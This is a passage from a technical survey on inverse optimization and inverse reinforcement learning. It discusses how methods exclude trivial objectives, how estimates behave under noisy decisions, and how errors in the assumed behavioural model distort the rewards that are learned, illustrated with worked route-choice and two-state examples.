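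If the constraints are known and the objective is linear in its parameters, a convex loss is the natural first choice. Squared decision error still has a statistical advantage when decisions are noisy, because the true parameters minimize its expected value if the noise averages to zero. When the constraints are unknown, a differentiable optimization layer may be the only practical option, and it is worth training from several starting points. Tan and colleagues also recommend comparing it with a gradient-free method such as COBYLA, which works reasonably well with few parameters.

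## Trivial objectives and how each method excludes them

The suboptimality loss is zero even when the observed decision only ties for optimal, so the zero objective fits any data perfectly. Each method needs a rule to exclude such objectives, and several of the usual rules exclude less than they seem to.

### Degenerate and merely ambiguous objectives

This section distinguishes four cases. The reward vectors in the table are from the two-state example and list the rewards for staying, going and being in state 2.

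| Case | Example | What it implies about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zero objective | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing |
| Same return for every policy | (1, 1, 1) or (0, 1, −1) | Nothing, as long as the transitions stay the same |
| Tie between the main alternatives | w = 0.5, where routes A and B both cost 2 | Excludes routes that cost more than 2, but does not choose between A and B |
| Difference in scale or shaping only | (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 0) | Going at once is best |

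Rewards that give every policy the same return are the zero reward plus a shaping term. A constant reward has this property under any transitions, but the reward (0, 1, −1) can lose it when the transitions change. If a road opens from state 2 back to state 1 and using it earns nothing, an agent that keeps moving between the two states earns 1.33, while one that stays in either state earns 0.

The last row shows ambiguity rather than degeneracy, because all three rewards have the same optimal policy. Any of them captures what the expert's behaviour can show, which the zero reward does not.

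### A route that no positive weights explain

Suppose the traveller has a third route, C, which now has time 2.5 and toll 2.5, and takes it every day. Let the weights on time and toll be a and b, neither of them negative. C costs no more than A only if b ≥ 3a, and no more than B only if a ≥ 3b. Both conditions hold only when a = b = 0. (Splitting trips equally between A and B gives an average time of 2 and an average toll of 2, which is better than C on both counts.)

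Here is what the methods return for this traveller:

| Method | Weights (a, b) | Evidence of a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality loss | (0, 0) | None: the loss is 0 |
| Closest exact fit to a prior guess of (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 0) | None, apart from the distance to the guess |
| Suboptimality loss, weights adding up to one | (0.5, 0.5) | The loss is 0.5 |
| Structured hinge loss with a margin of 1 | (0, 0) | The loss is 1 |
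| Maximum likelihood with τ = 1 | (0, 0) | The model predicts C for only a third of trips |

No method can find good weights, because none exist. The last three rows at least show that time and toll do not explain the choice of this traveller, who may like the scenery on C. An analyst who used either of the first two methods and looked only at the fit would conclude that the model was perfect.

### Fixing the size of the objective

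The most direct way to exclude the zero objective is to require the objective vector to have length 1, as Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues do in defining the incenter. But vectors of length 1 do not form a convex set, since the midpoint of two opposite ones is the zero vector. One way around this is to fix the largest absolute entry at 1 instead, which splits a linear inverse problem with n unknown costs into 2n linear programs, one for each entry and sign.

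Requiring the weights to sum to one is easier, because it is a single linear constraint. It is safe if the analyst knows that no weight is negative. Otherwise it also excludes legitimate objectives, such as the weights (1, −1), which sum to zero, for a traveller who dislikes delay and prefers to pay more.

Neither rule helps if the features do not distinguish between the decisions. If the only feature is time plus toll, A and B both score 4, so every non-zero weight is as uninformative as zero.

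In an MDP, excluding zero is clearly not enough. Kim and colleagues require non-negative rewards that add up to one, and they note that this still allows the constant reward. Adding demonstrators cannot remove it either, because under a constant reward nobody falls short of the best policy. Besides their selection rule based on a poor baseline policy, they suggest two further constraints:

- Every action that no demonstrator took must be worse than the best action by some minimum amount. In the two-state example, a minimum of 0.1 means that r(go) + r(2) − 2r(stay) must be at least 0.2.
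- If the analyst knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some amount, the learned reward must reproduce that gap.

A constant reward cannot satisfy the second constraint, and it satisfies the first only if the tolerances for the demonstrators are large. However, the first constraint can lead the method to infer a preference that the demonstrator doesn't have. For example, a driver who always takes one of two equally good roads gives no evidence that the other is worse.

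A method that excludes constant rewards can still learn an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one of the tools properly. They tested how often the model scored a correct solution above a nearly correct one, where a constant reward would get 50 per cent. Across tests with one to five demonstrators, their method averaged 70 per cent and a maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32 per cent. Much of what the baseline learned from the demonstrations was the demonstrators' mistakes.

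### Margins and prior guesses

If the data are exact and the method allows no shortfall, a required margin excludes zero, constant rewards and ties. If the method allows shortfalls, the margin only penalizes these cases. The zero objective then has a loss equal to the largest required margin, and for the traveller on C, every other choice of non-negative weights has a higher loss. A structured hinge loss is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the loss at zero.

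Ahuja and Orlin's rule, which picks the explanation closest to a prior guess, returns weights that produce a tie whenever the guess does not already explain the data, as happened with the guess of w = 0.3. It can also return zero, which is the closest point if the guess is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to every member of the set. This happens for the traveller on C even if we allow negative weights. A person who enjoys both delays and tolls would take C, but a prior guess of (0.3, 0.7) is closer to zero than to the weights of any such person.

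Junca and Leiva describe their penalty for departing from the prior guess as the key to finding plausible objectives. The result depends heavily on the penalty's weight α. For the expert in the two-state example who stays with probability 0.1, and with a prior guess of (0, 0, 1), their program gives going an advantage, r(go) + r(2) − 2r(stay), of 1 − 0.158/α. The advantage is 0.84 when α = 1, but once α falls to about 0.16, it is zero and the program returns a tie. An analyst with no prior information might set the guess to zero, but then the program returns zero.

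### Why zero is not a free answer under entropy

In a model with an entropy term, the zero objective makes all routes equally probable, which the data may contradict. If there are two routes and the traveller takes A on eight trips out of ten, the fitted weight of 0.85 makes those trips about seven times as probable as the zero objective does. If there are three routes, ten trips in a row on route C have a probability of 1 in 59,049 under the zero objective.

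In an MDP, the zero reward makes behaviour uniformly random if every state offers the same number of actions. Otherwise, behaviour favours states with more choices ahead, as in the two-state example. Constant rewards and other shaping terms give the same predictions as the zero reward, so testing the zero reward against the data also tests them.

If the observed behaviour is uniformly random, the zero objective is the right conclusion under this model. The analyst cannot tell an indifferent traveller from one with strong preferences who chooses very badly.

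### Observing decisions under other conditions

A few observations under different tolls can exclude any particular tie. For example, the tie between A and B at w = 0.5 disappears when the toll on A rises to 5.

More data cannot exclude the zero objective, which belongs to the inverse-feasible set of every decision in every feasible region. Changing the transitions in an MDP can exclude a reward such as (0, 1, −1) but not a constant one. An analyst who relies on optimality conditions therefore needs more data and also a normalization rule, which excludes the objectives that data cannot.

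### Ties in decision-focused learning

Regret also needs a rule against trivial objectives, because several decisions can be optimal under the predicted costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas observe that if regret were calculated from whichever of these decisions is best under the true costs, a model could achieve zero loss by predicting zero costs every day.

Their unambiguous SPO loss counts the worst of the tied decisions instead:

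max over x′ in X(ĉ) of c\* · x′ − c\* · x(c\*),

where X(ĉ) contains every decision that is optimal under ĉ. For the four days on the mountain and valley roads, predicting zero for both roads now gives a total regret of 20 + 20 + 20 + 60 = 120, compared with 20 for the least-squares line.

The repair excludes the zero prediction but not predictions close to it, because dividing all predicted costs by a thousand changes neither the recommended decisions nor the loss. SPO+ penalizes this shrinking because its margin uses the recorded costs, which fixes a scale. The total SPO+ loss for the zero prediction is also 120, compared with 44 for the least-squares line.

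### The circumcenter and its guarantee

After excluding trivial objectives, an analyst usually still has many left. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) choose the objective with the smallest worst-case regret on a new problem that the analyst knows nothing about in advance. They assume that the true cost vector has length 1 and that the feature vectors of any two available decisions are at most 1 apart.

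Let δ be the features of the recommended decision minus those of the truly best one. The recommended decision is optimal under ĉ, so ĉ · δ ≤ 0, and its regret is c\* · δ. The largest possible regret is sin θ if the angle θ between ĉ and c\* is less than 90 degrees, and 1 otherwise. For angles below 90 degrees, the worst case occurs when δ is perpendicular to ĉ, so the two decisions tie under ĉ and the wrong one is chosen.

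To limit the worst case, the analyst should therefore choose the vector whose largest angle to any member of the inverse-feasible set is as small as possible. This vector is the circumcenter, the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains the set. If that largest angle is below 90 degrees, regret cannot exceed its sine. Besbes and colleagues show that for some sets no method can guarantee a lower limit.

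After one trip on A, non-negative weights give a circumcenter of w = 0.71 and a worst-case regret of 0.38. After the trip on B at the higher toll, the circumcenter moves to w = 0.58 and the worst-case regret falls to 0.16. The circumcenter and incenter are the same when there are only two weights. With more weights they can differ, and the circumcenter can be harder to find, because it depends on the set's corners, which can be exponentially more numerous than the walls that determine the incenter. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the largest angle for a single candidate is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

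The guarantee also covers only one new decision. If the analyst recomputes the circumcenter after every observation, total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the circumcenter can lie on the edge of the set, just as the circumcenter of a right-angled triangle lies on its longest side. A bad sequence of problems can then make the analyst choose wrongly every time while each observation removes very little of the set. Besbes and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the set in an ellipsoidal cone and using the cone's center. Any mistake that adds much regret then removes a substantial part of the cone, and total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

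### Averaging the rewards

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider worst-case choices too cautious and arbitrary choices too optimistic. They minimize the average shortfall over the feasible reward set. The shortfall under a reward r depends on the policy only through its return r · d, where d is the policy's occupancy measure. This return is linear in r, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid.

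Averaging over the rewards requires weighting them, and their set is unbounded. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others before any expert behaviour is observed. Similarly, in the route example, if all values of w from 0 to 1 are equally likely and the toll on A is 5, A is optimal with probability only 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the value function and of each action's disadvantage, which gives every deterministic policy equal weight.

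Each reward in the inverse-feasible set combines state values v(s) with penalties g(s, a). Under these limits, the values are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The penalty is zero for the expert's action and has the same positive average for every other action. After rescaling, the centroid is therefore 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state the expert visits. If the expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model and visits every state, the same argument gives log π(a | s) as the centroid.

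The centroid is easy to estimate because it does not involve the transition probabilities. Suppose a deterministic expert visits 100 states and each recorded trip has at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching the rarest of them. If the trips are long enough, about 76 trips are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence.

But the result contains little more than the behaviour itself. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the direction commands in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy based on the centroid tried to repeat the expert's commands, whereas an expert who wanted to reach a particular square would have used the opposite ones. Giving equal weight to every policy is also a strong assumption, since most possible policies in a large city don't lead to any particular destination. Lazzati and Metelli say they use these weights as a mathematical tool and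 do not claim that experts' rewards follow them.

### Is the ambiguity worse in inverse reinforcement learning?

Chan and colleagues argue that the problem is more serious in IRL than in inverse optimization. Reward shaping gives infinitely many rewards for any optimal policy, whereas the comparable weakness of inverse optimization is scaling, which a normalization constraint often easily removes.

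This is true of the traveller with two non-negative weights, but not of inverse optimization in general. Suppose the analyst infers a separate cost for every road in a network. Adding a minute to each road into a junction and subtracting a minute from each road out of it does not change which route is best. This is shaping without discounting, and it arises whenever a linear program has equality constraints.

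One of Chan and colleagues' applications needs both corrections. It treats recommended pathways of cancer care as shortest paths through a network and infers the cost of each step. The model fixes the sum of the absolute costs at one, which is a non-convex constraint, and requires the total cost of the steps into each node to equal the total cost of the steps out. The second condition leaves exactly one cost vector from each set of vectors that differ only by shaping.

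The same repair works for an MDP with known transitions. In the two-state example, requiring the reward to be perpendicular to every shaping term leaves only multiples of (−2, 1, 1). Fixing the reward vector's length then leaves two rewards, one that favours going and one that favours staying, and the expert's choice determines which one to keep.

IRL has a harder problem when the transitions change, because shaping terms, unlike changes of scale, can then alter the best policy. Choosing the circumcenter does not help, because the unrestricted set contains each shaping term and its opposite. Every candidate is at least 90 degrees from one of the two, so its worst-case regret is 1, the largest possible. Restricting the reward to a few features can remove this ambiguity, but only if no combination of the features is a shaping term. Time and toll do not meet this condition under the original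 tolls, because they add up to 4 on both A and B, but they do once the toll on A changes.

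## Noisy decisions and convergence to the right objective

When decisions contain errors, more data can make an analyst certain of a wrong objective, whereas if every decision is optimal, more data can only rule out wrong objectives. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right target as the data grow, and that target can be either the true objective or the best decisions. If the traveller's true weight is 0.7, an estimator that converges to 0.75 finds the best route at the original tolls but not the true objective, and it recommends the wrong route when the toll on A is between 5.67 and 7.

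### A traveller who makes mistakes

Let the traveller follow the exponential choice model from maximum-entropy IRL with τ = 0.5, or equivalently a precision, 1/τ, of 2. At the original tolls, A's advantage is 4 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.8, so the probability of taking A is

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.8)) = 0.832.

With an unlimited number of observed trips, the average suboptimality loss is 0.832(2 − 4w) for weights below 0.5 and 0.168(4w − 2) for weights above 0.5. It is zero at w = 0.5, where the routes tie, and 0.13 at the true weight. Minimizing the loss gives w = 0.5 for any mixture of trips on A and B.

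With a required margin of 1, the average hinge loss for weights between 0.25 and 0.75 is

0.832(3 − 4w) + 0.168(4w − 1).

The loss falls as w rises to 0.75. Above 0.75, only the trips on B add to the loss, and it rises again. The estimate is therefore 0.75, as it would be for any majority on A.

Maximum likelihood matches the probability of 0.832, which requires precision × (4w − 2) to equal 1.6. An analyst who knows the precision is 2 gets the true weight of 0.7, but one who wrongly assumes a precision of 1 gets 0.9, and one who wrongly assumes 4 gets 0.6.

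A fourth method picks the weight whose predicted route most often matches the observed one. If a tie counts as a match with either route, this method also returns 0.5.

These errors are much smaller if the tolls vary. The last column of the table shows the limiting estimates when the toll on A is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10.

| Method | Estimate at the original tolls | Estimate with varied tolls |
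|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality loss | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Hinge loss with a margin of 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Matching the observed routes | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Maximum likelihood, precision 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Maximum likelihood, precision 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Maximum likelihood, precision 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The only consistent methods here are matching the routes and maximum likelihood with the right precision, but the other estimates are close enough for many purposes. In this example, varying the tolls helps more than changing the loss.

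### Matching decisions instead of measuring suboptimality

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) formally defines the two targets. An estimator is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameters. It is risk consistent if its prediction error converges to the lowest error that the assumed forward problem allows. Risk consistency is well defined even if the assumed problem is wrong and no true parameters exist.

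They prove that two earlier methods lack both properties. Keshavarz and others minimized violations of the KKT conditions, and Bertsimas and others minimized violations of a variational inequality, another way to express optimality. Both methods measure how suboptimal the observed decisions look, although the noise is in the decisions themselves.

The heating example shows how this goes wrong. The household can heat for 0 to 3 hours a day and minimizes ½x² − vx, now with v = 2.5. It heats for 2.5 hours every day, but a faulty meter reads 2 or 3 with equal probability. For a reading y, the variational method uses the slope of the objective at y to estimate how much the household could gain by moving to another feasible decision x:

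max over x of (y − v)(y − x).

For v between 2 and 3, a reading of 3 looks too high, and the household could move down by 3 hours. A reading of 2 looks too low, but the household could move up by only 1 hour. The average loss is

½[3(3 − v) + (v − 2)] = 3.5 − v,

so the estimate converges to 3. Squaring the violations of the KKT conditions and adding them up gives 2.64. In both cases the constraints, which have nothing to do with the meter's errors, distort the estimate.

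Aswani and colleagues instead minimize the average squared distance between the observed and predicted decisions, which gives 2.5. To see why this works in general, let the observed decision be x\* + ε, where x\* is optimal under the true parameters and ε is noise, and let x(θ) be the decision predicted by parameters θ. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the conditions under which the agent decides, the cross term vanishes and

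E‖x\* + ε − x(θ)‖² = E‖x\* − x(θ)‖² + E‖ε‖².

The last term does not depend on θ, so the true parameters minimize the expected loss. They are the only minimizer, and the estimator converges to them, under three main conditions:

- The noise has mean zero and finite variance, and is independent of the conditions and of the true decision.
- Every other parameter vector predicts different decisions with positive probability.
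- For any given parameter vector, ties between optimal decisions have probability zero.

The proof also needs bounded parameters and bounded feasible regions with an interior. The traveller example violates the condition on ties when tolls are fixed, because w = 0.5 then produces a tie on every trip. When tolls vary continuously, each weight produces a tie at only one toll.

Ties also complicate risk consistency. At the original tolls, the share of mismatched trips is zero at w = 0.5, but 16.8 per cent just above it and 83.2 per cent just below it. An estimate can therefore approach the minimizer without its prediction error approaching the minimum. Aswani and colleagues prove risk consistency when the forward objective is strictly convex, which rules out ties. For linear programs, they prove a weaker version in which the predictions include all nearly optimal decisions.

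### When the suboptimality loss still works

If the objective is linear in the decision, noise with mean zero does not bias the plain suboptimality loss. The expected loss is

E[c · (x\* + ε) − c · x(c)] = E[c · x\* − c · x(c)],

exactly as it would be without noise. The true objective still minimizes it, and an analyst who excludes the zero objective can recover the true one under similar conditions. This doesn't contradict the negative result above, which requires only that the earlier methods fail in some problems. But the cancellation is fragile. A noisy observation can fall outside the feasible region and look better than any feasible decision, which makes its loss negative. Squaring the losses or replacing negative ones with zero brings the bias back.

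The suboptimality loss fails there because the traveller's mistakes don't have mean zero. Someone who should always take A can err only by taking B. More generally, if the best decision is a corner of the feasible region and every observed decision is feasible, the errors cannot average to zero unless they are all zero. Aswani and colleagues count departures from optimal behaviour as a source of noise, but for linear programs their assumption of mean-zero noise fits measurement error better than mistaken decisions. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since matching routes recovered 0.7 when the tolls varied.

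### The price of consistency

Matching decisions is NP-hard, even when the forward problem is convex. Aswani and colleagues prove this by showing that a method for matching decisions could also find the best simple approximation to a three-dimensional array of numbers, which is known to be hard.

They offer two algorithms. The first tries a grid of parameter values and solves a convex problem for each, which is practical for up to four or five parameters. The second averages decisions made under similar conditions to remove noise, then fits an objective to the averages. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, but it requires that the constraints be known and that the objective be strictly convex and linear in the parameters.

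Removing the noise can take a lot of data. With m observed conditions and n observations, the upper bound on the error of the averages falls as n^(−1/(18m)). Even with one condition, halving this bound takes about 262,000 (2¹⁸) times as many observations. The bound may be pessimistic, but similar cases do become rarer as m grows.

*A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* replaces the hard matching problem with a convex one and keeps a guarantee. Its analysis assumes noise with mean zero and optimal decisions that are almost always unique. The main idea is easiest to see if the regularized forward problem is itself correct, so that its solution x̂(θ\*) under the true parameters equals the average observed decision in each situation. The expected loss at θ minus the expected loss at θ\* is then the average amount by which x̂(θ\*) falls short in the regularized problem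 for θ. If the regularizer is τ times a 1-strongly convex function, this shortfall is at least τ/2 times the squared distance from the best decision:

excess loss ≥ (τ/2) E‖x̂(θ) − x̂(θ\*)‖².

With τ = 0.1, for example, an excess loss of 0.01 limits the mean squared distance to 0.2. The suboptimality loss has no such bound because it has no regularizer. Reducing τ brings the regularized problem closer to the original one but weakens the bound.

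A small decision error also implies small regret, since regret is at most the length of the true cost vector times the distance between the two decisions. The reverse is false, because a traveller who is nearly indifferent between two very different routes can take either with little regret. Bounding the parameter error also requires that different parameters lead to different decisions.

The theory covers noise in the decisions but not in the costs, which the paper examines only by experiment.

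### The hinge loss with three or more outputs

With two routes, the hinge loss at least found the right route. With three, it may not do even that. Suppose a traveller takes route A with probability 0.4 and routes B and C with probability 0.3 each, and the model can give each route any score. Every wrong route has a required margin of 1. If all scores are equal, the expected loss is 1. Raising A's score by a small amount k reduces the loss to 1 − k when the traveller takes A and increases it to 1 + k otherwise, so the expected loss becomes

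0.4(1 − k) + 0.6(1 + k) = 1 + 0.2k.

Equal scores are therefore best, and the model cannot tell that A is the most common choice. This happens whenever no output has a probability of at least one half. Shi, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction*, contrast this with the conditional random field loss, which reproduces the probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and so picks A. They propose a weighted average of the two losses and prove that it picks the most probable output if the weight on the conditional random field loss exceeds

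1 − (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − 2p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and p₁ is below one half. In this example, any weight above 0.5 is enough. If the second route had a probability of 0.35 instead, the weight would have to exceed 0.75.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues ask which error measures make the structured hinge loss consistent when the required margin equals the error. Here, consistency means that minimizing the expected loss leads to the output with the lowest expected error. They prove that the measure must be a distance and that any three outputs must have a common midpoint. This is an output z, possibly one of the three, for which

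Δ(y, y′) = Δ(y, z) + Δ(z, y′)

holds for every pair among them.

Many common measures fail this test. For example, if a word can be a noun, a verb or an adjective, each pair of labels is at distance 1 with no label between them, so counting wrong labels does not give a consistent loss. The same is true of three routes of four roads each that share no roads, unless the network has another route halfway between them.

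The hinge loss is consistent when errors are measured by distances along a tree, such as the difference in toll between the predicted and observed routes. Suppose routes A, C and B have tolls of 3, 2 and 1 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expected error is then 0.9 for predicting A, 0.7 for C and 1.1 for B. The hinge loss correctly gives C the highest score, even though A is the most probable route.

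Any distance works if one output has a probability of at least one half. This condition is reasonable for nearly deterministic tasks but hard to meet for long outputs. If the most probable label for each word had a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the other words, the most probable labelling of a 20-word sentence would have a probability of only 36 per cent.

### Repairing the hinge loss

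The structured hinge loss can also take its maximum over probability mixtures of outputs. Nowak-Vila and colleagues restrict this maximum to the mixtures under which the observed output would be the best prediction. In the example with a margin of 1 for every wrong route, the restricted loss is smallest when A's score is 1 above the other two. The restricted loss is consistent whenever the original is, and also for some error measures where the original fails. Another version, the max-min-margin loss, is consistent for every error measure, but it is harder to compute and does not reduce to an ordinary support vector machine with two outputs.

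*On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017) constructs convex losses that are consistent for any error measure. The simplest uses least squares to fit each output's score to minus the error of predicting it. With unlimited data, each score equals minus the expected error, so the best output has the highest score. In the example with three routes, if every mistake has the same penalty, the scores are −0.6, −0.7 and −0.7.

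A consistent loss may still need too much data. Osokin and colleagues study the calibration function, which gives how close the training loss must be to its minimum to guarantee an expected error within a chosen amount of its own minimum. If only a completely correct output counts, the allowed gap in training loss is inversely proportional to the number of possible outputs. A 20-word sentence with ten possible labels per word has 10²⁰ possible outputs. Error measures that give partial credit can avoid this problem, but only if the scores have a structure that matches the error measure.

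They also give an example in which an inconsistent method may be preferable. The error measure combines whether the output is an exact match, with a weight of 0.4, and whether it belongs to the correct group. A method that scores only groups is not guaranteed to reduce the excess error below 0.2, but it can reach that level exponentially faster than the consistent method.

### When SPO+ finds the best decisions

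In decision-focused learning, the costs are random, and the right prediction is their average c̄ given the features. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that c̄ minimizes the expected SPO+ loss if the costs are symmetric around it. Suppose the model predicts c̄ + e. By symmetry, 2c̄ − c has the same distribution as c. Substituting it into the first term of SPO+ gives

E[SPO+ at c̄ + e] − E[SPO+ at c̄] = E[(c + 2e) · (x(c) − x(c + 2e))].

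The right side is the average amount by which x(c) falls short of the best decision after the costs shift by 2e, so it is never negative. c̄ is the only minimizer if the feasible region also has an interior, the distribution is continuous over all cost vectors and the best decision under c̄ is unique.

Normally distributed costs satisfy the assumptions about the distribution. Travel times don't, because they cannot be negative and include occasional long delays, like the mountain road that takes 160 minutes on one day in five. A road network's flow constraints also leave the feasible region without an interior. This is less serious, because the extra minimizers differ from c̄ only in ways that don't affect the ranking of routes.

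With finite data, an analyst can only approximately minimize the SPO+ loss. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) shows how small the excess SPO+ loss must be to guarantee an excess regret below ε. If the feasible region is a polytope, the excess loss must be below a constant times ε². If the region has a smooth, strongly curved boundary, as in a portfolio problem with an entropy constraint, a constant times ε is enough. If the excess loss falls as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, halving the regret bound takes 16 times as much data for the polytope and 4 times as much for the curved region.

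These results do not establish an advantage over least squares. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan had already proved that the excess regret of least squares is at most the diameter of the feasible region times the square root of the excess squared error, which is the same order as the polytope result. Least squares also finds c̄ without assuming symmetry. The SPO+ theory assumes that the model can predict any cost vector for any features. It therefore does not cover restricted models, such as the straight line fitted to the snow data, which are where SPO+ did best in experiments.

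### How quickly IRL converges

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their 1/n rate for min-max IRL when rewards are linear in d bounded features and every change in the weights changes behaviour. Their proof relies on the sample loss differing from its limit only through the average features of the demonstrations. With random data, the squared error in this average falls as 1/n, and the curvature of the loss converts this into an error in the weights. The error measure therefore counts errors more heavily in weights that strongly affect behaviour. Earlier bounds on the excess loss fell only as 1/√n.

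If the traveller's true weight is 0.7 and the precision is known to be 2, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.033 after 100 trips and 0.017 after 400. The weight is harder to estimate when the traveller's choices are more consistent. If the true weight were 0.9, the traveller would take A on 96 per cent of trips, and the standard error after 100 trips would be about 0.064.

No estimator can improve on the 1/n rate, even if the analyst already knows that the true weights lie in a narrow range. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, however narrow the range, every estimator has a squared error of at least a constant times τd/n for some weights in it, with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. Min-max IRL matches this limit up to logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the reward class contains a reward that explains the expert. Its error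 can be larger when transitions are random.

Behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate if a simple formula with d features describes the policy itself. IRL therefore has a statistical advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy. If no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, min-max IRL still converges at the 1/n rate, but to the best-fitting reward in the class.

| Method | Noise assumption | What it recovers | Known failure |
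|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality loss | Errors in decisions have mean zero; linear objective; zero excluded | True objective, if different objectives lead to different decisions | Mistaken choices pull the estimate towards ties |
| Violations of optimality conditions | No noise | Objectives that explain the data | Converges to a wrong objective when decisions are noisy |
| Matching observed decisions | Errors have mean zero; ties have probability zero | True objective and best decisions | NP-hard |
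| Fenchel-Young inverse optimization | Errors have mean zero | Best decisions, apart from smoothing; the objective under a further condition | No guarantee when the noise is in the costs |
| Structured hinge loss | One output has a probability of at least one half, or errors are distances on a tree | Output with the lowest expected error | Can give equal scores when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |
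| Least-squares scores for outputs | None | Output with the lowest expected error | May need exponentially many examples |
| SPO+ | Costs are symmetric around their average; unrestricted predictions | Average costs and best decisions | Skewed costs can lead to the wrong decision |
| Maximum likelihood and min-max IRL | Exponential choice model with the right precision | Reward weights, if different weights lead to different behaviour | A wrong precision or choice model biases the weights |

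## Wrong behavioural models and use of the objective in new settings

For the error-prone traveller with a true weight of 0.7, the hinge loss gave an estimate of 0.75 and maximum likelihood with the wrong precision gave 0.9. Both estimates correctly rank route A above route B. But the traveller may later have to choose between a route with time 1 and toll 6 and one with time 3 and toll 1. At the true weight, their costs are 2.5 and 2.4, so the second is better. Both estimates rank the first higher, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.1.

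The two estimates are no longer equally bad at higher tolls. With the estimate of 0.75, the fast route looks best up to a toll of 7, where the regret is 0.4. With the estimate of 0.9, it looks best up to a toll of 19, where the regret is 4. Good decisions between A and B do not show that either objective is correct, or which one is safer to use elsewhere.

### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless

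Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an analyst who has unlimited data but assumes a different behavioural model from the one the demonstrator follows. They ask whether the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The ranking matters if the best policy may later become unavailable.

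Boltzmann rationality is another behavioural model, besides exact optimality and maximum causal entropy. It makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and τ is a temperature. A maximum causal entropy agent instead takes the randomness of its own future actions into account.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
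|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature τ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight |

The two noisy models look similar but can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent in the two-state example stays 55 per cent of the time, so staying is its best action. An analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy with τ = 1 calculates r(go) + r(2) − 2r(stay) = log 0.45 − 2 log 0.55 = 0.40 and concludes that going is best. Under that model even an indifferent agent would stay 62 per cent of the time, so 55 per cent looks like a preference for going.

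The estimate of 0.9, which came from a wrong precision (the inverse of the temperature), is consistent with the table because it ranks A above B, and the theorem does not cover other routes. Requiring the weights to add up to one also contributes to the error, because the wrong precision then has to change their ratio. If the analyst observes several tolls and leaves the size of the weights free, assuming a precision of 1 instead of 2 only doubles both weights, to 1.4 and 0.6, and every recommendation stays correct.

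When no reward in the class fits, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's min-max estimate converges to the reward that fits best. Which reward that is depends on the settings in which the analyst observed the expert, which is why the same wrong precision gave 0.9 at the original tolls and 0.68 with varied tolls.

### Slightly wrong discount factors and transitions

None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would.

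*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards. It removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms, scales what remains to length 1, and halves the Euclidean distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned and true rewards can be at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. The proof covers any behavioural model that is unaffected by shaping, provided that actions affect the transitions.

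The two-state example shows why. For a discount factor γ, going at once is best when

(1 − γ) r(go) + γ r(2) ≥ r(stay).

The rewards (0, 1, 0) and (0, 30, −29) differ only by shaping when γ = 0.5, so an analyst who assumes 0.5 cannot tell them apart. If the discount factor is really 0.51, the left side is 0.49 for the first reward and 14.7 − 14.79 = −0.09 for the second, so staying is optimal under the second. With a smaller error in γ, the shaping term must be larger to change the optimal action, but an unrestricted class of rewards allows shaping terms of any size.

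A wrong transition model causes similar problems when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose a driver gains 100 if a road turns out to be clear and loses 100 if it is blocked. An analyst who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely cannot distinguish this reward from a reward of zero. If the road is actually clear 51 per cent of the time, taking it has an expected reward of 2.

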